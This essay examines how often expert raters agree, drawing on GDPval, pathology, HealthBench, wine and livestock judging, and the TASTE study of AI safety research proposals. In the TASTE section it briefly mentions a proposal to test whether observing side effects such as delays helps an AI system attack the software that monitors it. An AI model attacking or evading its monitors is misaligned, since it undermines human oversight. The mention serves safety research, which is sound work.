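When GDPval's graders disagreed, picking the model's work by mistake would often have done little harm, but sometimes a great deal. OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to the human professional. In 23% of their ratings, these experts thought the model's work was better. Their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. They judged it unfit for use in about 29% of the ratings, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it would give a patient the wrong diagnosis.

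### What happens when models match the experts?

Agreement between GDPval's graders was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weaker work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. This suggests that agreement will fall as models approach expert quality.

The win rates alone would account for part of that fall. If a model wins a share w of its comparisons and there are no ties, two graders from the same pool must agree at least w² + (1 − w)² of the time on average. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so its graders had to agree at least 78% of the time. The minimum is 52% for GPT-5, which won 39%, and 50% for a model that wins half.

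These are only minimums. Graders would often disagree about a model that wins half of its comparisons if its work were close to the professional's on every task, but they would agree nearly all the time if it were clearly better on half the tasks and clearly worse on the others. So agreement will fall to the minimum only if quality becomes close on individual tasks, not just on average.

The leading models have since passed the experts. According to the project's 2026 conference poster, *GDPval*, the best model wins or ties about 74% of its comparisons. That raises the minimum agreement again, to at least 56% on GDPval's measure, however many were ties. If models keep improving, agreement should eventually recover as graders consistently prefer the model's work. But in the 2026 conference version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues still report 71% agreement, the figure for the 2025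 models.

The closest test is *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), though it covers another kind of work. Five experts, mostly computer scientists, ranked reports from deep-research systems on scientific questions. For each question, an expert read three reports, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each of 200 sets of three, which gave 600 pairs of reports. The agreement rates below count a tie as a third verdict.

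| Systems compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |

The same experts agreed 18 points more often when comparing the best system with the worst than when comparing the two best. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Six systems make 15 pairings. If the pairs of reports were spread evenly, each pairing has only about 40, and the margin of error on the difference is about 21 points. The researchers also chose the best and worst systems from a ranking based on the experts' own judgments, which favours high agreement when comparing those two.

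Differences in overall quality between systems cannot explain all the results either. Experts agreed no more often across all six systems than on the two best, so they must also have disagreed often about some systems far apart in the ranking. Leaving out Elicit, whose reports often confused experts in a related test, raises the agreement rate only to 57.0%.

These rates would be higher on GDPval's measure, which gives half credit when one rater declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that this half credit raises overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. The higher figure looks like a mistake, because even half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%.

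Agreement scores can also fall when outputs are alike. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts scored analyses of lung-cancer data by AI agents with and without extra instructions, called skills. The experts' scores for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point gap between the two kinds of agent. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was −0.15, but this statistic falls when items are similar, even if raters are just as careful. The sample was also small, so −0.15 is a poor estimate of how well such experts would agree on more varied work.

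### Breaking work into parts

Agreement on professional work can be almost perfect when raters judge one specific requirement at a time. *MKA* (2026), another test of AI agents on professional tasks, applied GDPval's formula to pass-or-fail verdicts on separate criteria. With no ties, the formula gives the ordinary agreement rate, which was 99.8% across 50 pieces of work. All three raters agreed on 99.7% of the criteria.

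Lopsided verdicts could inflate that rate, but probably not by much. Even if 90% of the verdicts were passes, raters would agree by chance only 82% of the time, and kappa would be 0.99. A better explanation is that the criteria remove much of the difficulty. Whoever wrote them had already decided what to look for, so the raters did not have to make the kind of decision GDPval's graders did, such as whether a clearer layout made up for a missing section.

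In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), three experts audited 460 judgments about financial models built by AI agents, and agreed with each other 89.4% of the time (weighted kappa 0.85). An AI judge matched the experts' consensus on 91.2% of the most mechanical points, 85.0% of those about assumptions and 82.9% of those about valuation. Assumptions and valuation are harder to check, because a reader can redo a sum but has to decide whether a growth forecast is plausible. Lv and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their deep-research experts agreed more about law than about the arts. But the drop from 91.2% to 82.9% is in the AI judge's agreement with the experts, and the experts' agreement with each other may not fall in the same way.

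### Breast biopsies

A larger test, from medicine, has a reference answer for every case. Pathologists examine breast tissue under a microscope and place it on a scale from harmless to cancerous. Two of the steps in between are atypia, in which abnormal cells raise the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts.

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) gave 115 practising pathologists in eight US states 60 cases each from a set of 240. The pathologists saw one slide per case and had no time limit. Three leading specialists had examined every case separately and then met to settle a reference diagnosis. All three had agreed on 75% of the cases before they met.

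The practising pathologists matched the reference 75.3% of the time, but the rate varied greatly by diagnosis. The last column below gives the lowest possible agreement rate between two pathologists, calculated from the spread of their verdicts within each category by the same reasoning as for GDPval.

| Reference diagnosis | Cases | Specialists matching it before the meeting | Practising pathologists matching it | Lowest possible agreement between two pathologists |
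|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| DCIS | 73 | 97% | 84% | 72% |
| Harmless, without atypia | 72 | 91% | 87% | 77% |
| Atypia | 72 | 80% | 48% | 38% |

*Lost in digitization*, a review of research on digital slides, describes a breast study with a similar pattern, in which concordance was 94% for invasive cancer and 37% for atypia.

Atypia is difficult partly because it lies between milder and more severe categories, so pathologists can err in either direction. Their readings were too mild 35% of the time and too severe 17% of the time. Elmore and colleagues point out that tissue changes gradually from one category to the next, so some cases lie close to a boundary that doctors have drawn.

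Two diagnoses can therefore look similar under the microscope but lead to very different treatment. A woman whose atypia is mistaken for DCIS may have unnecessary surgery or radiation, while one whose atypia goes unnoticed may miss extra screening. The disagreement would be harmless only if patients near the boundary did about equally well with either treatment. The study didn't follow patients and found no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predicted outcomes better than the practising pathologists' did. A diagnosis that differs from the expert consensus therefore isn't necessarily a medical error.

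The overall rate of 75.3% probably underestimates agreement in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of the set but makes up only 4% to 10% of biopsies. Outside the study, pathologists can also examine more slides, order extra stains or ask a colleague.

The pathologists could partly tell which cases were difficult. They matched the reference on 81% of the cases they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder. But they rated most cases as easier, so the easier cases still account for about 54% of mismatches. Sending only the cases they rated as harder to a second pathologist would therefore miss more than half of the mismatches.

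Much of the disagreement about atypia may come from pathologists' own inconsistency. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a test in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but for only 53% of atypia cases. The atypia figure is only slightly higher than the 48% of atypia readings that matched the reference in Elmore and colleagues' study. If pathologists had consistently applied different thresholds for atypia, they would have repeated their own diagnoses far more often.

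## Do experts agree more than other raters?

Experts agree more than other people in some fields but not others. Weather forecasters agree almost perfectly, while stockbrokers hardly agree at all. The pathologists who disagreed so often about atypia were all practising specialists. Even so, psychologists have long treated agreement as a test of expertise.

### Agreement as a test of expertise

In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that experts should agree with one another. If a question has a correct answer and two people know how to find it, they will give the same answer, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. By the same reasoning, an expert should be self-consistent, since a judge who gives different answers to an identical case cannot be right both times. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) treats both agreement and self-consistency as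 necessary for expertise and concludes that experienced wine judges mostly fall short.

For numerical ratings, the argument can be made exact. If two judges' ratings each correlate at v with the true values, their correlation with each other, r, must satisfy

r ≥ 2v² − 1

Two judges who each correlate at 0.90 with the truth must therefore correlate at 0.62 or more with each other. If two judges correlate at only 0.40, they cannot both correlate with the truth at more than √((1 + 0.40) / 2), or 0.84. Like the accuracy limit for preference labels, 0.84 is only a maximum.

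One reply to Einhorn is that real experts can belong to rival schools. A cattle judge who puts muscle first will rank the same animals differently from one who puts sound legs first, though both may be skilled at spotting what they look for. Einhorn's argument assumes a single correct ranking, and here there may not be one. Shanteau, a psychologist who studied experts in many occupations, pointed out that writers have historically seen disagreement as necessary.

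A second reply is that agreement is weak evidence of skill even where a correct answer exists. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed expert panels' forecasts on questions whose answers later became known. How much the experts agreed did not predict how well their panel performed.

### Agreement and self-consistency across professions

Shanteau also compared professions, using correlations from earlier studies. The first two columns of figures below are from his comparison. The last column divides one of these by the other to estimate how much of the experts' stable judgment is shared, as for ratings of faces.

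| Profession | Correlation between two experts | Correlation between one expert's repeated judgments | Shared part of stable judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 97% |
| Auditors | 0.76 | 0.90 | 84% |
| Livestock judges | 0.50 | 0.96 | 52% |
| Clinical psychologists | 0.40 | 0.44 | 91% |
| Stockbrokers | 0.32 | Below 0.40 | Over 80% |

Livestock judges often disagree with one another, as do clinical psychologists, but for different reasons. The livestock judges nearly always repeat their own verdicts, so they must be applying different standards, as the rival-schools argument predicts. Averaging their ratings would produce a compromise between those standards. The psychologists contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, and averaging several psychologists' ratings would remove much of this noise.

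These figures come from separate studies of very different tasks, so small differences between professions mean little. Ashton's review supports the general pattern, with self-consistency higher than agreement in wine judging and in all six fields he compared it with: medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. Individual judges also varied widely within every field.

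Shanteau attributed the differences between professions mainly to their subject matter. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he noted that researchers who studied physicists and other experts on stable subjects had reached favourable conclusions about expertise, while those who studied experts on human behaviour had not. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015) that experience improves judgment only if the task is predictable and people get immediate, accurate feedback. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a psychologist may never find out whether a diagnosis was right.

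Accuracy can vary just as much within a profession. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* lists a study in which two expert forecasters and two students predicted the weather. Their forecasts correlated with the actual weather at 0.96 for temperature and 0.71 to 0.74 for rain and snow. In another, seven meteorologists estimated the chance of hail from radar images, and the correlation was only 0.43. Experts' profession is therefore a poor guide to how much they will agree on a particular task.

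### The Weiss–Shanteau index

David Weiss and Shanteau wanted to recognise experts without knowing the right answers or asking other experts. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), they proposed an index based on two things an expert should do, which are to respond differently to different items and similarly to similar ones:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, a researcher has one judge rate each item at least twice. Discrimination is the variance between items, and inconsistency is the variance between ratings of the same item. Both are "mean squares" from a standard analysis of variance.

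Suppose two judges each score four wines twice. The first gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, then 3, 4, 6 and 7. The second gives 4, 5, 5 and 6, then 5, 4, 6 and 5. Neither judge changes a score by more than one point, but the first separates the wines clearly and the second hardly does. The first judge's discrimination is 9.67 and inconsistency is 0.25, and dividing one by the other gives an index of 39. The second judge's discrimination is 0.67 and inconsistency is 0.50, which gives an index of 1.3.

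The index measures a judge's self-consistency on an unusual scale. With two ratings per item, an index of F corresponds to an intraclass correlation of (F − 1) / (F + 1) between the judge's own ratings. This correlation is 0.95 for the first judge and 0.14 for the second. Because the index measures only consistency, it cannot detect a judge who is reliably wrong. For example, someone who scored wines by the weight of the bottle would get a very high index. Weiss and Shanteau accepted this and described a high index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

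Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 golfers putted at a target from nine places. Rankings of the participants by the index and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. A third ranking, by closeness to the group's average response, correlated highly with accuracy in both experiments. Agreement with others was a good guide to skill in these tasks, although Weiss and colleagues warn that people may agree on poor answers.

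The index has also failed to separate experts from novices. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. Another drawback, as Lee et al. (2012) point out, is that each person has to answer the same or very similar questions repeatedly. Few preference datasets include enough repeated comparisons to calculate the index.

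### Experts and novices judging the same things

Comparisons between professions cannot show what expertise adds, because the tasks differ too. A better test gives the same items to experts and novices.

Expert agreement matters in creativity research because the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, counts a work as creative to the extent that expert judges agree it is. The judges know the field and rate poems, stories or collages separately, without a definition of creativity. In 2008 James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues had ten experts and 106 novices rate 205 poems to test whether novices could replace experts. The novices agreed with one another less than the experts did, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at only about 0.2. A later study of short stories found a correlation of about 0.7 between novice and expert ratings.

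The correlation for poems was low evidently because the novices as a group responded to something other than what the experts valued. Careless rating by individual novices cannot explain it, because averaging 106 people's scores removes most individual errors. Adding more novices would only have measured the group's response more precisely.

Machine translation shows a similar split. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark the errors in translations while looking at the whole document. The professionals ranked the systems very differently than earlier crowd workers had, and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some of the difference may come from the method, since the crowd workers gave overall scores instead of marking errors.

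The evidence from preference comparisons is less clear. In OpenAI's summary study, researchers did not clearly agree with each other more often than hired raters did. For InstructGPT, the unscreened contractors agreed with each other more often than the screened ones did.

Yan and colleagues had two groups of raters judge 209 pairs of answers from a Chinese language model, covering general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. The "expert" group were highly educated in-house raters with several rounds of training. The other group were hired from the general public. Each group rated the first answer in each pair as better than, equal to or worse than the second. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

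When Yan and colleagues counted only better-or-worse judgments, the groups matched on 77% and contradicted each other on 6.5%. These total less than 100%, so the count must still include some pairs that one group called a tie. Where both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one 77 / (77 + 6.5), or about 92%, of the time. Training therefore seems to have affected mainly whether raters saw a difference, and much less which answer they preferred. But the comparison gives no agreement rate within either group, so it does not show whether the trained raters agreed more among themselves.

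Yan and colleagues also report that an AI rater, based mainly on GPT-4, matched the trained in-house group on 64% of pairs. This figure is not comparable with the outside raters' 70%, although the paper presents it as a drop. The AI judged only 85 pairs, chosen mostly because the two human groups had disagreed about them. It matched the outside raters on just 44% of those pairs, so it was closer to the in-house group.

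### Physicians in HealthBench

Doctors' judgments of AI answers provide one of the largest tests of agreement among experts. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, measures how well language models respond to health questions. To check its grading, physicians judged whether responses met specific criteria, such as seeking missing information or making an emergency referral. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two judges.

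The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so two of them agreed on roughly 78%. Since 77% of all verdicts were passes, two physicians would agree by chance about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was therefore about 0.37. Some of this agreement comes from criteria that nearly every response meets. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute about 16% of the variance in verdicts to differences between criteria, and without it, chance-corrected agreement falls to roughly 0.3. OpenAI's figures for agreement between physicians are lower than 78%, ranging from 55% to 75%, probably because OpenAI weighted passes and fails equally.

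After correcting for chance, these physicians agreed no more than typical raters in preference datasets. Differences in strictness explain almost none of their disagreement, since which physician was judging accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Missing information mattered more, as physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They split on 13.4% of cases where the uncertainty was purely medical, which suggests they could recognise an open medical question and agree on how a model should handle it.

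Physicians who judged cases within their own specialty did not agree more often either. This is weak evidence that specialist knowledge does not increase agreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged. Only physicians gave verdicts, so HealthBench cannot show whether laypeople would have agreed less.

*MeditronFO* (2026) compared an AI grader, the language model Gemma-4-31B, with the same physicians. It scored Gemma against their verdicts using macro F1, which combines the share of passes a grader finds with the share of its passes that are right, does the same for fails, and averages the two results. A perfect score is 1. Gemma scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against one another, so Gemma matched the physicians slightly better than they matched each other. This doesn't show that Gemma knows more medicine,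 because its verdicts may simply be closer to the majority's.

Differences in strictness lowered agreement much more in *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* (2026), in which three experts scored exercise plans written by a language model. The intraclass correlation for their averaged total scores was 0.139, which implies about 0.05 for a single expert. One expert consistently gave lower scores than the other two, but all three rated the plans from the second stage of the study above those from the first. The sample was too small for a precise estimate, and the confidence interval ran from −0.35 to 0.48.

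### Rating philosophical arguments

Some questions have no answer key and no agreed method for producing one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected arguments about such questions in fields including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. They reasoned that people who disagree about whether a theory is true can still agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts that each defend a position. Raters scored every critique from 0 to 1 on overall quality and six other features, including how central its target is to the position and how strongly it attacks that target.

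One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because a report of what somebody believes is a factual statement. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which points out that the moral claim enters through the second premise. The language model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

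Six people rated the critiques. Cooper rated 946 of them, and the others rated between 25 and 211 each. The three who shared the most critiques with her differed from her first ratings by 0.14 to 0.16 on average, using a weighted measure in which the overall score counts for half. GPT-5, the best of the language models tested, differed from her by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same critiques. These differences cannot be converted into an agreement rate or a kappa. They also depend on the mix of critiques, because most were weak, and two raters who give low scores to nearly everything will differ little.

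The researchers examined disagreement more closely on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two rated some, without seeing one another's scores. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told not to change a score just because others disagreed. Individual raters were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the final average before the meetings and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterwards. All of these distances are smaller than they would be if the average excluded the rater's own scores.

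Some of the early disagreement came from haste or oversight. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI ratings as she did so, but the researchers thought these helped little compared with checking again.

Agreement was highest for critiques that were clearly good or clearly bad. In the middle of the scale, raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 without finding a concrete reason. The hardest disagreements to resolve were over what a text meant, such as whether a vague critique had made the good point it seemed to be approaching. Raters also differed over whether a position's author had already allowed for an objection. Raters' own philosophical opinions mattered less. In one case, raters with opposite views on a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique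 was.

This supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, at least for these raters. But they were a small group working on the same project, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. The study included no novices or experts from a rival school, so it cannot show whether the raters agreed because of philosophical skill or a shared outlook. Experts also do not always agree this closely at first. Those who compared AI safety proposals for TASTE, a 2026 test of research judgment, agreed at close to chance before discussing the proposals.

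### When expertise raises agreement, accuracy or neither

Expertise raises agreement when experts replace guesswork with a method that leads them to the same answer. If raters make independent errors and training improves their accuracy from 70% to 84%, their agreement rate rises from 58% to 73%. Weather forecasters are a clear example, because they work from the same data and all find out the next day whether they were right.

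Expertise can improve accuracy without raising agreement when novices agree for a bad reason. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 60% of pairs. Novices who always choose the longer one agree on every pair and are right 60% of the time. Experts who check the content, and are each independently right 84% of the time, agree on only 73% of pairs. A developer who judged the two groups by agreement would choose the less accurate novices. The translation study suggests how this could happen in practice, if crowd workers reward fluent sentences and professionals notice changes in meaning.

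In fields without useful feedback, expertise may improve neither accuracy nor agreement. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists diagnosed patients no more accurately than psychology students did. The psychologists in Shanteau's comparison also agreed poorly, both with each other and with their own earlier judgments. Despite their years of practice, confidence and credentials, these psychologists had few chances to discover their mistakes.

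## Why do raters disagree, and can agreement be raised?

Suppose two raters read two answers to a question about back pain and choose differently. One may have accidentally skipped the sentence that makes her preferred answer wrong. One may have been nearly indifferent and would choose the other answer tomorrow. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether bed rest helps. Or they may agree on the facts but apply different standards, because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one.

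Averaging over more raters removes most of the noise from slips and unstable judgments. When raters hold contradictory beliefs about a fact, at least one is mistaken, and only evidence will correct the mistake. Raters who apply different standards can disagree without either being wrong. An agreement rate does not distinguish these cases, so a developer who wants to raise it first has to find out why the raters differ.

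### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, divide the unwanted variation between professional judges into three parts. Level noise comes from differences in how severe the judges are on average. Stable pattern noise comes from each judge's lasting tendency to treat particular cases more harshly or leniently than that average would predict. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's verdicts on the same case, due to mood, fatigue or whatever came before. If each part is measured as a standard deviation, their squares add up:

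total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Organisations can measure noise with an audit, in which many professionals judge the same cases separately. One of the book's main examples is a 1981 study by Kevin Clancy and colleagues, in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average prison term was 7.0 years, and two judges' sentences for the same defendant differed by 3.8 years on average. Total noise was 3.4 years, level noise was 2.4 years, and pattern and occasion noise together were also 2.4 years. The study can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise because each judge saw each case only once.

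A preference comparison removes level noise, such as differences in how generously raters score. Asking the judges which of two defendants deserved the longer sentence would therefore have halved the variance.

Hönekopp's analysis of faces has the same three parts, which he calls generosity, private taste and noise between sessions. He did not treat private taste as an error, but Kahneman and colleagues count lasting differences between judges as noise because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge is available. A lasting difference is therefore noise only if the question should have one answer. Preference datasets mix requests that should have one answer, such as for a drug dose, with requests that can have several good answers, such as for a poem.

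### Raters who disagree with themselves

Unstable judgment limits how far any remedy can raise agreement. If two raters are equally self-consistent, and their slips and changes of mind are independent, they can agree with each other at most as often as each repeats her own choices, and only if their tastes are identical do they agree that often. Participants in the memory study repeated 68% of their own choices after three days. Two raters with that level of consistency could agree on at most 68% of similar pairs, however well a developer aligned their standards.

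Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the raters or the task format. They took 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and recruited 33 raters from a graduate computer science course. Two raters judged each pair in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format, they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and chose the better one or said that neither was better. The researchers kept the instructions general to leave room for personal interpretation.

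Raters agreed at similar rates whether they compared two replies directly or scored each one separately. With ties counted as a third verdict, two raters matched on 59% of pairs when comparing directly, and on 54% when the researchers inferred each rater's preference from her scores. Weighted kappa, which treats a tie against a preference as a smaller disagreement than two opposite preferences, was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for scores. These results don't support the common assumption that comparisons produce cleaner labels than scores.

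A rater's direct choice matched the one implied by her own scores only 60% of the time, about as often as it matched another rater's direct choice. Only 12% of the cases were reversals, and the rest of the mismatches involved a tie in one format. Some of those ties are unavoidable, because raters using a five-point scale have to give equal scores to some replies that differ slightly.

Weighted kappa between a rater's own verdicts in the two formats was 0.50. Dividing the kappa between raters, 0.40, by this figure, as for the ratings of faces, suggests that raters shared about 80% of the stable part of these preferences, compared with 54% in Hönekopp's first experiment. The 80% is probably too high, because the two raters used the same format, while each rater's own verdicts came from different formats. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to have come from unstable judgment or the change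 of format, and less from lasting differences in taste.

The pattern of disagreement across items also suggests that fixed tastes were not the cause. If they were, the same two people should have disagreed about the same replies whether they scored them separately or compared them. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two raters were three or more points apart, which happened for about 10% of the separate scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 means exactly the same items. Unrelated disagreements would have given roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

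The researchers conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Two raters per item are too few to support this well. If opinion were evenly split on a fifth of the items and unanimous on the rest, two raters who made a new choice each time would disagree on 10% of items in each format. Only half of those disagreements would recur in another format, giving an overlap of 0.5 even though the items caused every disagreement. The observed overlap is lower than that, so the format probably did matter, but by less than the low overlap suggests.

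### When opinion is divided

Michael Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a different view of the causes in *Diverging Preferences*, which examined disputed pairs in two preference datasets. They sorted the disagreements into ten types under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and rater errors. Most disagreements were not errors. For example, a request may have two reasonable readings, or one rater may find a refusal prudent where another finds it useless. They also found that standard reward models fail to distinguish a response that everyone prefers from one that only a majority prefers.

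Their finding is harder to reconcile with the evidence on self-consistency than it first appears. A reader of a disputed pair can nearly always find a reason to prefer either response, even if the rater who chose it was unsure. Sorting disagreements by their apparent reasons therefore tends to undercount unstable judgments, which would show up if the same raters repeated the same comparisons.

Small panels make it hard to identify the pairs on which people are divided. If 90% of people prefer one response, three raters will split on 27% of such pairs. If people are evenly divided, three raters will be unanimous 25% of the time. With 25 raters, a developer could call a pair divided if at least eight raters dissent from the majority, and would misclassify both the 90% pairs and the evenly divided pairs less than 5% of the time.

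In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present Infinity-Chat, a dataset of real requests that have many good answers, such as asking for a metaphor about time. Across 50 of these requests, they collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses and 25 scores for each of 750 single responses. The votes were often widely spread, and on some pairs the raters chose every option about equally often.

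The researchers then compared the raters' average scores with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. The correlations were substantially lower for responses that divided the raters. Jiang and colleagues suspect that models learn mostly from examples on which people agree. Part of the drop may be statistical, though. When raters are split on a pair, the two responses tend to have similar average scores, and correlations fall when the scores being predicted differ little.

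Twenty-five votes also cannot show why people are divided. An even split could come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes or from 25 people who hardly care. A developer might offer each group a different model in the first case, but would gain nothing from offering different models in the second.

### TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to raise agreement on a task where it started near chance. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and they needed reliable human verdicts to test the models against. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One proposal was to test whether observing side effects such as delays helps an AI system attack the software that monitors it.

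The raters were ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and four of them judged each proposal. Each rater first worked alone, scoring the proposals from 1 to 5 and marking her confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each rater revised her own scores. Reading and scoring 15 proposals took 90 minutes, and discussing them took another 60.

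Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other pair, so one partner persuading the other could not by itself raise the agreement figure. This is a stricter test than comparing people who had talked to each other, as OpenAI did when its researchers reached 95% agreement.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement rate before discussion | Agreement rate after discussion |
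|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The comparison leaves out ties, so chance agreement is 50%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all confidence levels, a change well within the margin of error. The published 15-point improvement, from 53% to 68%, also requires discarding every judgment that the rater was not strongly confident about. Applying the same filter to the judgments made before discussion would have raised agreement by six points.

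The remaining nine-point rise, from 59% to 68%, is uncertain. The 68% figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way, and the margin on the rise is about 17 points. If the rise is real, the discussions probably helped raters learn which of their opinions others would share. Agreement rose for strongly confident judgments and fell for the rest, so confidence became a better predictor of agreement while average agreement stayed about the same.

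Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores would have worked as well as discussion. They took the strongly confident judgments from before the discussion and averaged each rater's scores with her partner's. Agreement was 57%, compared with 68% after discussion, and they conclude that discussion adds something new. The 57% is based on only 44 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

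### How 53% became 77%

To build the final test, the researchers kept only pairs of proposals that one rater, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence in both scores. This ruled out many pairs, because nearly three-quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs to choose from. After they limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs from 50 proposals remained.

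The researchers estimate that other raters agree with the labels on 77% of these pairs. Often no one in the other discussion pair had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. This brings back level noise, since a strict rater may have scored one proposal and a generous rater the other. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another rater had scored both, agreement was 83%.

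Four proposals appear ten times each, and excluding them lowers agreement to about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs. One rater supplied roughly 40% of the labels, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

The selection made the task easier, so the 77% does not measure how often AI safety researchers agree about proposals in general. Among strongly confident judgments on proposals for different questions, requiring a gap of two points instead of one raised agreement from 64% to 79%. Agreement rose because the remaining pairs had clearer winners, not because the raters had become better at judging. Accepting easier pairs in exchange for higher agreement is reasonable for a test set.

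Filtering is less attractive for training data. Under the independent-error model, the 328 preferences given before discussion, with 53% agreement, carry about 14 bits of information in total. The 58 strongly confident preferences given after discussion, with 68% agreement, carry about 16 bits. These estimates are very rough because agreement is so close to chance, but they suggest that the procedure mostly concentrated the information in fewer labels, while adding two-thirds to the raters' time.

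### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements from transcripts of the recorded discussions, list the causes and assign each disagreement a main cause. The last column below is an assessment of what might settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading |
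| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One rater did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work | 23% | Doing the experiment |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Fixed weights, if the raters accept them |
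| Other | 19% | Unknown |

In one disagreement, a rater favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) leave detectable traces. She saw it as a simple first step that later work could build on. Her partner, citing research he knew of, thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. They agreed to differ. She gave the two proposals equal scores but still put the jailbreak proposal first, and he kept the other slightly ahead.

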